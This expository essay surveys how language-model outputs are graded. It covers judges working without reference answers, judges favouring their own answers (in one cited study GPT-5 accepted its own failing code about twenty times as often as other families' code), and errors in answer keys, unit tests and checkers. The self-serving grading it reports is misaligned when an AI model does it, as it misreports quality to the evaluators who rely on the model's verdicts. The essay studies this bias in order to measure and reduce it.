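Essays and summaries have no single correct version, so an evaluator may have to grade them without an answer key. Treating one good example as the key can make the grading worse. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge looked for errors in 310 summaries and flagged more of the correct sentences as wrong when it was given a reference, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. The paper concludes that a reference helps when there is one acceptable answer and harms when there are many.

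A judge may not grade such work well by itself. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that their ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. In Lin's study, the judges gave the six sets of essays almost the same marks whatever guidance they had, but without human graders we can't tell whether the essays were equally good. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) did compare a model's grades with human assessments, and found that they differed substantially on open-ended work from the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber.

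A better argument is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633. A judge could grade that question accurately without a key, even if it couldn't solve it. But the advantage depends on the question. Checking whether 17 boxes of 24 pencils hold 408 takes about as much work as answering the question, and checking a median over hundreds of papers means collecting the data again. The low kappas in *No Free Labels* on questions the judges had got wrong suggest that for many finance questions, too, checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding it.

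The best-known evidence for model judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench. As Lin notes, it reported that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. GPT-4 was therefore a reasonable substitute for a human judge in predicting which of two chatbot responses people will like.

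This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even about preferences. If a judge chooses between two responses and each is equally likely to be the preferred one, guessing gives 50% agreement, so 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.6. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. They argue that reporting raw agreement, the usual practice, systematically overstates how well judges can discriminate between responses.

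Predicting which answer people prefer is also different from judging whether an answer is correct. People can prefer the clearer of two wrong answers, so a judge could predict their choices perfectly without being able to tell that both are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues tested fairly directly whether skill at predicting preferences carries over to judging correctness. They gave five leading reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, pairs of responses in which exactly one was correct. The best model had a kappa of 0.44 and the worst 0.24. METEOR, an older program that measures word overlap with a reference answer, scored 0.28, although it had the expert's answer to compare with and the reward models did not. GPT-4o, judging similar pairs without a reference, had a kappa of 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't.

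So a judge's agreement on preferences carries over only partly to correctness, and least on questions the judge can't solve. Before using a judge without a key, an evaluator should test it on a sample with reference answers, as Kranti and Vajjala recommend. The sample needs many hard questions, because a judge that does well on easy ones may still accept most of the wrong answers to hard ones.

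## Do models favour their own answers?

A judge that makes mistakes can still rank models correctly, as long as it makes them at the same rate for every model. Suppose Model C answers 50% of a benchmark correctly and Model D answers 55%. A judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30% for both models gives C 62.5% and D 65.8% by the formula for the observed score, so D is still ahead.

If the judge accepts only 10% of D's wrong answers and still accepts 30% of C's, D's score drops to 56.8%, and C wins by almost 6 points. With D's FPR at 10%, the weaker model, C, would score higher at any FPR above 18.5%.

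Model C could easily be the judge. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own responses higher than equally good responses by others. It is hard to measure because someone has to establish that the responses are equally good.

### Bias or better answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own news summaries, the more it favoured them when judging. But even an unbiased model should choose its own summaries most of the time if it is strong and its competitors are weak. News summaries have no answer key, so the results could not fully separate bias from correct judgements that the model's own summary was better.

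Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, where they could check every answer. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of a fixed set of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders and had to reply with a single letter to choose one answer, the other or a tie.

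Self-preference is legitimate, in their terms, when the judge chooses its own answer and only that answer is right. It is harmful when the judge chooses its own answer and only the rival's is right. They measure the two with different denominators, counting only pairs with exactly one right answer:

$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{own answer chosen and right}}{\text{own answer chosen}}$$

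$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{own answer chosen and wrong}}{\text{own answer wrong}}$$

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97%, meaning that when it chose its own answer, it was nearly always right to do so. Its harmful rate was 86%, meaning that when its answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it usually still chose its own.

These figures are compatible because Qwen2.5-72B was seldom wrong when a rival was right. If a judge always chose itself without reading either answer, and its own answer was the right one in 97 of 100 such pairs, its legitimate share would be 97% and its harmful rate 100%. A high legitimate share is therefore poor evidence of good judging. The same problem affects the study's finding that models which solve more problems also judge more accurately (the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.90). Chen and colleagues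 measured judging accuracy only on pairs that included the judge's own answer, so a strong model would do well by always choosing itself.

The 86% is also less reliable than it looks. It is an equally weighted average of the rates against the seven rivals: 53% against GPT-4o, 50% against Mistral-Small and 100% against each of the other five. Some of the 100% rates probably come from a handful of problems. One of those five rivals was Llama-3.2-1B, which is about a seventieth the size of Qwen2.5-72B, and there can't be many problems that the small model solved and the large one got wrong.

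### Swapping in another model's mistake

Harmful self-preference occurs, by definition, on questions the judge got wrong. Without an answer key, a judge is least reliable on questions it can't solve, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, rather than because the answer is its own.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They take a question that the judge got wrong and have it choose between its own answer and a better one. Then they replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model and repeat the comparison. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

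$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer with an average probability of 54.1%. This is lower than 86% partly because Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's vote probabilities instead of counting its final verdicts. Most of the apparent bias came from a general difficulty in telling right from wrong answers. The remaining 20.0 points are statistically significant, although they come from only 20 wrong answers.

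The team applied this control to four earlier studies, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. In the news-summary experiments, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

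The reduction varied widely between judges. On MATH500 it averaged 98.8%, but ranged from 63% for Qwen2.5-72B to 118% for Llama-3.3-70B. A reduction of more than 100% means the judge graded its own mistakes more harshly than other models' mistakes, and such cases pull the average up. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23 points after the control, and Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 19 points.

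A judge with no self-preference by this definition can still inflate its own model's score. Suppose it accepts 60% of wrong answers to questions it can't solve and 10% of wrong answers to questions it can, whoever wrote them. Nearly all of its own wrong answers are to questions it can't solve, so its FPR on them is close to 60%. If half of a rival's wrong answers are to questions the judge can solve, its FPR on the rival's answers is 35%. This difference is enough to reverse a close ranking. Roytburg and colleagues' control helps to explain why a judge's errors favour its own model, but all of those errors, including the 89.6%, still affect the leaderboard.

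### GPT-5 and the tests its code failed

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the largest measured effect. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge reads one response and decides whether it meets each criterion on a list, rather than comparing two responses. Pombal and colleagues made the criteria fully objective by using LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. For each of 5,685 hidden unit tests, the judge had to decide whether a program would pass, and running the program showed whether the judge was right.

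Twelve models each wrote programs and judged the programs of all twelve. The main measure is a judge's false positive rate (FPR) on tests that its own programs failed, divided by its average FPR on tests failed by programs from models in other families. A family is a group of related models from one developer. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Judge | FPR on its own code | FPR on other families' code | Ratio | Gap in points |
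|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 20 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −1 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely accepted other models' failures, which makes the denominator tiny. It was the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. If it had accepted 10% of other models' failures, the same 36-point gap would have produced a ratio of 4.6. Llama 4 Maverick has a larger gap than GPT-oss-120B but a much smaller ratio, because it accepted most failures from every model.

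The gap was the widest of any judge's, and the small denominator does not explain it. The effect on GPT-5's score would be modest, though, because its programs failed only 337 tests. GPT-5 wrongly accepted 128 of those, which adds about 2.3 points to its pass rate over all the tests.

GPT-5 may also be unable to detect bugs that it failed to avoid, just as the judge repeated the mistake on the pencil question. Because GPT-5 is a strong programmer, its remaining bugs tend to be subtle. Pombal and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

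Pombal and colleagues first sorted the programs by how accurately all twelve judges assessed them. If GPT-5 accepted its own failures only because they were hard to spot, its ratio should fall to about 1 among programs of similar difficulty. The ratio was 13.7 where the judges were right 50–60% of the time, 14.7 at 60–70% and 7.4 at 70–80%. At 80–90% it was zero, because GPT-5 accepted none of its own failures there. They conclude that self-preference persists after allowing for difficulty. But GPT-5 seems to reject its own code when the fault is easy to see, which fits an inability to spot subtle bugs at least as well as it fits favouritism.

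On tests that both GPT-5 and a comparable model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to accept its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to accept its own as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, so the margins of error are wide (3 to 13 for Claude), but neither range includes 1, which would mean GPT-5 was equally likely to accept both models' failures.

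That rules out the difficulty of the test as the whole explanation, but how hard the bug is to spot could still matter, since two programs can fail the same test, one through a subtle misreading and the other through an obvious slip. A better experiment would put GPT-5's bug into another model's program and see whether GPT-5 still missed it. Roytburg and colleagues ran a similar check, using only substitute answers that were wrong in the same way as the judge's, and their overall results held up.

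On IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple instructions such as avoiding commas, self-preference was much weaker. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it broke only 32 instructions and wrongly passed itself on 7 of them, too few to rule out a ratio of 1.

### Medical answers

Judges matter most for work that no program can check. Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that cover accuracy as well as subjective qualities such as tone. They had no objective truth to compare against, so they used the majority verdict of five models from different families as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for each model differed from the reference, then subtracted that judge's average difference across all the models.

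Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6. The shifts of "up to 10 points" in the paper's abstract are therefore a worst case, from a very small model. Of the other ten judges, five marked themselves down slightly and five gave themselves bonuses of less than 3 points. These figures may be somewhat too low, because the reference included votes from judges of every family. When Pombal and colleagues left OpenAI's model out of the reference, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

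In the worst case, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score and marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. Together, these shifts come to 23.4 points, almost exactly the gap between the two models' reference scores (47.7 and 71.2), so an evaluator relying on this judge would have found them equally good. Some of this is the usual tendency of a weak judge to narrow the gaps between models. But narrowing would also have helped the two Llama 4 models, which scored lower than Gemma 3 4B, and they gained less than 2 points each, while Gemma 3 12B, a close relative of the judge, gained 8.5.

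Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every judge they tested. They gave 620 questions from practising US doctors to eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the team calculated

$$\text{bias} = \text{average rank from the seven other judges} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

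The answers stay the same and only the judge changes, so writing better answers does not make a model look more biased. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 positions. It gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other seven judges gave them an average rank of 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B had the smallest bias, at 0.32 positions.

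These figures don't reliably rank the judges by bias, because a model whose answers already rank high can't move them up much. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias could not be much more than 1. Its bias was 0.97, which means that Opus ranked its own answers first almost every time.

Self-preference here is also measured as disagreement with other models, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. One judge could be right about its own answers and the other seven wrong, but this can't be true of all eight, since only one answer can be the best. OpenAI's two judges and Claude Opus 5 each ranked their own answers above about 90% or more of the competing answers.

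### Judges that mark themselves down

A model can also be biased against its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. To find responses of equal quality, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every response out of 10, and paired responses whose average scores were within a quarter of a point. They measured how often a judge chose its own response in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a given response in similar pairs written by two other models.

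LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own responses 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had a bias close to zero.

The method depends on the two scoring models. Their scores for the same responses had a rank correlation of 0.66, so some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal. If both scorers undervalue a certain style, a model that writes in that style and rightly chooses its own response will look biased. On a deliberately difficult sample, human experts agreed with the method about which pairs were equal 79.8% of the time.

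Even so, the negative results are a reason not to treat self-preference as a fixed property of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself in this study, but it gave itself a bonus of 1.5 points on HealthBench and accepted its own failing code almost twice as often as failing code from other model families. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and use that figure to correct its scores on another.

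### Names, labels and style

A judge might favour its own response because it knows or guesses who wrote it, or because it likes the style and reasoning it would have used itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated these possibilities by having models select prewritten sentences, which removed differences in writing style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, and did so 30 times. Each model still had recognisable habits of selection. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

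Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. Much of this was deserved; Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also scored its selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. They found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, though the average was not significant in a statistical model that let the effect differ between judges. The effect varied considerably between judges in that model, so an average near zero may combine some that favour themselves with others that do the opposite.

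The team then told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The label moved scores by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. Most judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

In a follow-up with research proposals, the same labels had a smaller and less consistent effect. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

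Hiding authorship did not remove the bias in the grading of the medical answers. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the questions with the name of the model on every answer, the average bias was 1.15 positions, compared with 1.24 with the names hidden. The difference was small, and one would expect showing the names to increase the bias rather than reduce it.

The labels may explain the difference between the experiments. "Your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, but "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge recognises that name as its own. The medical answers also had a writing style, which the story selections lacked. The bias in judging the medical answers was just as strong without names, which suggests that judges were responding to the text itself, perhaps to its format, its length or the way it was argued.

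Pombal and colleagues found some evidence that recognition causes self-preference. They asked nine open models whether each program was their own. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognised its own program and 0.72 when it did not. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way if judges are more likely to claim code that looks correct to them.

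### Relatives and home-made benchmarks

If style and shared mistakes drive self-preference, models should also favour answers from models with similar training, and on LiveCodeBench they did. GPT-5 accepted failed solutions from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, 11.9 times as often as those from other families. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted each other's failed solutions 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as those from other families.

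Judges don't always favour models from their own family. On HealthBench, the two Llama judges were harder on each other's answers than on other families'. In their medical rankings, Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.27 positions for families and 1.22 for single models. But the family average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't measure how much a judge favours other models in its family.

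A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test questions. *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks* (2025) studied tests in which a model produces the texts to translate and then grades the translations. Each step favoured the model that made the test, and the two together favoured it more. One reason was that the generated texts lacked variety. Using an independent judge would not remove the advantage a model gets from writing the questions.

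### What reduces the bias

Hiding authorship takes almost no effort, and the label experiments are reason enough to do it. It matters most when a model reviews its own drafts, because the prompt may reveal who wrote them. But the medical rankings show how much bias can remain even when the prompt doesn't identify the author.

A more direct remedy is to use a judge from a family that has no model in the comparison. This removes the judge's preference for its own family, but its error rates may still differ between models, as Claude Opus 5.5's did in the solar cell study. An evaluator who wants to rank models should therefore estimate the judge's error rates for each model separately.

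Panels dilute the preferences of any one judge. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. GPT-5 judging alone accepted its own failed tests 20.2 times as often as other families', while the panel accepted GPT-5's 4.2 times as often. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures fell from 1.8 to 1.3, and the ratio for Qwen 3 235B's did not clearly change.

A majority vote works best when judges make different mistakes, and these judges made some of the same ones. Even on tests that every model's program had failed, their verdicts agreed more often than chance would predict, so they must have accepted some of the same failures. GPT-5 also voted on its own code. A panel could easily exclude judges from the same family as the model being graded, but each model would then have a different set of judges, and some sets would be more lenient than others.

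A panel can also include much weaker judges. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, while those of fellow panel member Qwen 3 235B were right 65% of the time. On IFEval, where the members were closer in ability, the panel was at least as accurate as each of them.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-7B wrote out its reasoning instead of replying with one letter, its harmful rate on MATH500 fell from 57% to 19%. The rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell only from 71% to 56%. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their control and got inconsistent results, with self-preference tending to rise in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval and found no reduction in self-preference. Claude's accuracy rose from 84%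 at its default setting to 92% with high effort, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63.

These results can all be true. Chen and colleagues counted how often a judge chose its own wrong answer, and reasoning can reduce that count simply by making the judge more accurate. The other two studies compared a judge's errors on its own work with its errors on other models' work. If reasoning helps a judge catch more mistakes in its own work, but helps more with other models' work, its harmful rate will fall while its ratio rises. Reasoning may therefore be worthwhile for accuracy, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on it to make a comparison fair.

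Having models judge each quality of a response separately may reduce this bias somewhat. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two responses on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, one at a time, and took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% among the most biased models.

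## When is a fixed answer key wrong?

The makers of a fixed answer key settle it before any model responds, so every model faces the same standard and no response can influence it. Unit tests, for example, judge a program the same way whoever wrote it. They exposed a bias in GPT-5, which accepted its own failed programs about 20 times as often as those of other model families. Anyone who has the key can also repeat the grading and dispute a particular entry, which is harder with a judge whose verdicts change from run to run.

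A wrong entry in the answer key does not change the order of the models if every model loses the question, because all the scores drop by the same amount. But some errors favour models that write briefly or that saw the solutions in training, and these errors can change the order.

### Errors in the reference answers

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, contain errors. In virology, the worst subject, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, including 33% with a wrong answer in the key, 14% that were unclear and 4% with more than one correct answer.

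Harder benchmarks can have worse answer keys because fewer people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

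Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole exam, passing 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in grading, so the 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. The effect on scores is a better guide. After the revisions, seven recent models gained 8 to 12 points on the text-only questions overall, and 30 to 40 points on those where the wording or the answer had changed. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, the changed questions must be roughly a quarter of the total.

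The revisions separated two models that had been tied but otherwise left the order of the seven models unchanged. They narrowed some gaps, including Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, which shrank from 15.5 points to 11.8.

Some of the gain may come from how the team looked for errors. Reviewers compared each reference answer with repeated attempts by several leading models, so they were likely to examine an answer that differed from the models' answers. They were less likely to notice an error when the models gave the same wrong answer as the key. Correcting only the errors where the models' answers differed from the key would make the revised scores somewhat too high.

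Errors on a similar scale turned up in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from undergraduate to research level, that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

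A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. One problem in Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad problems, is to find all pairs of positive integers $(m, n)$ for which $mn - 1$ divides $m^2 + n^2$. The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but omits (9, 2), which also works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every such pair. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, confirmed that GPT-5 was right. Their model judge, GPT-5 mini, had marked the answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct.

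They also found 61 problems that had come with a figure in the original contest, and most were now missing it. For 28 of these, GPT-5 replied that it did not have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, whereas a guess would have had some chance of earning a point.

### Tests that pass faulty code or fail good code

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming agents, has 500 tasks taken from problem reports in open-source Python projects. The model writes a patch, or set of code changes, which counts as a solution if it passes hidden unit tests. OpenAI had engineers screen the tasks in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

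Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When the team ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed. They then had a language model write new tests to compare each passing patch with the developers' own fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference is not always a fault, so the team examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that weak tests had inflated the scores of the three tools studied by about six points.

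One of the faulty patches was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, that wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off. This removed the false error but also let SymPy accept coordinates that really were imaginary, and none of the benchmark's tests included such coordinates.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives a higher figure. Its automated auditor overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified by writing tests that the developers' fix passed and the model's patch failed. This method counts any such difference from the developers' fix as an error. Wang and colleagues could call only a minority of the differing patches certainly wrong, so 26.8% is probably too high as an estimate of faulty patches. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026)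 note more generally that comparing a patch with a reference fix can reject a valid alternative. They also describe an older case close to self-grading, in which the program under repair was the PHP interpreter and the patched interpreter could take part in judging its own tests.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for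 features missing from the description.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Overly strict tests therefore give an advantage to a model that has seen the developers' solution.

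OpenAI chose these tasks because a model often failed them, so the audit was good at finding tests that were too strict but not ones that were too lenient. Correcting only the problems it found would raise scores, and the faulty patches in Wang and colleagues' study would still count as correct.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of its 731 public tasks. If every broken task were impossible, the limit would be about 70%, so the models must have passed some broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this, because for 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass. Memory or a lucky guess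 at an unstated requirement may explain some of the rest.

### Finding the answer in the response

Even if every entry in a key is right, the scoring program can misread the model's answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained several models to reason in Greek and tested them before and after. Their prompt asked for the chosen option on a separate line, but their scoring program searched the whole response and took the last option mentioned. If a model answered B and then explained why C and D were wrong, the program recorded D.

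On one test, this fault made the newly trained model look 29.8 points better than the original. It lowered the scores of models that gave long explanations, but not of those that answered briefly. The fault disappeared when the program looked for the requested line first.

The same program misread Greek numbers. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so the program read 17.500 (seventeen thousand five hundred) as 17.5 and 3,5 as 35. The study was measuring how well models used Greek, and this error penalised them for writing it correctly, though it affected only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers.

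Mathematics benchmarks often use a rule-based checker, a program that tries to tell whether two expressions are equivalent. These checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples in which the checker rejected an answer because of the spacing in $f(x) = 2x$, or because the model wrote ∞ where the key had +∞. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such errors, reports that rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. At least 99% of the mathematics answers they accept are correct.

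If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 85.5%. The score also depends on the checker's settings. In one audit that the survey describes, four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers equivalent to the key. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with the same key and publish very different results. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

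Checkers do worst on answers that aren't a single expression. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, and found that a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them. Lists and text caused the most trouble. Gemini probably accepted some wrong answers, so 22.2% isn't an exact measure of the checker's true positive rate, but it's hard to believe that Gemini was wrong about most of the 78% that the checker rejected.

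### What multiple choice gives away

Multiple choice makes a response easy to compare with the key, since it only has to name an option, but it also makes the question easier. Suppose the pencil question came with four options: 391, 402, 408 and 415. A model could choose 408 without multiplying 17 by 24, because 7 × 4 is 28, so the answer must end in 8, and only 408 does. The options would also help the model that mistakenly got 398, since the absence of that number from the list would be a reason to try again.

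Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, saw that models typically worked out an answer first and, if it wasn't among the options, tried again or considered the options one by one. Partial knowledge can raise a multiple-choice score a lot. A model that knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions, and on each of the others rules out two wrong options and guesses between the remaining two, will score 75% on average.

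A model can even find the right answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it got 41%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and these may have made the correct one easier to spot.

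Those figures measure how much information the options contain, but such clues could account for a much smaller share of a published score. Qwen3-4B used the clues well only after training. Without it, the model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question may also be able to answer without the clues.

### Matching a free response to the key

In answer matching, the model being tested sees only the question and answers in its own words. A second model then receives the question, the response and the reference answer, and judges whether the response means the same as the reference. It doesn't have to determine whether the reference is correct. This method removes the multiple-choice options, still handles different wordings, and avoids most of the problems that model judges have without a reference answer.

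Chandak and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B's responses to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They used Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does, to measure each method's agreement with a rule-based checker.

| Method | Agreement (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| True-or-false verdict on each option separately | 0.43 |
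| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the key | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher, with the key | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher, with the key | 0.97 |

A model with 1.7 billion parameters did far better with the key than one with 671 billion did without it. About 85% of the errors under multiple choice were false positives, cases where Qwen2.5-7B chose the right option but could not produce the answer itself. The true-or-false method gave almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% and 52%), but its low π shows that it often credited the model for different questions.

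This test used a rule-based checker as the ground truth, and checkers of this kind often reject correct answers. But the matchers agreed with it almost perfectly, so it can't have rejected many correct answers here unless the matchers made the same mistakes.

The team hand-graded 800 ordinary-language responses on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Several models changed rank when they had to write their own answers instead of choosing from options. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

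These results cover only questions that have one correct answer and are specific enough to answer without seeing the answer options. Selecting such questions removed more than half of the original sets and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. Matching a response to the key can be harder than checking the response directly. If a question asks for any network of points that contains a loop, it is much easier to look for a loop in the response than to tell whether the network is the same as the one in the key. The human graders also compared responses with the key, so their agreement with the matchers shows that a model can apply a key as people do, but not that the key is right.

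### What the matcher still decides

Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience both use answer matching. AA-Omniscience, from the company Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) compared four models with human graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed most closely with the humans. It was not the most accurate model on the test itself, where Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%.

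The matcher gives each response one of four grades: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions cover many borderline cases. "San Francisco" is enough if the key has "San Francisco, California", and a misspelt name is accepted if it is clearly the same name. But version numbers must match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong if the key has "1.5.0".

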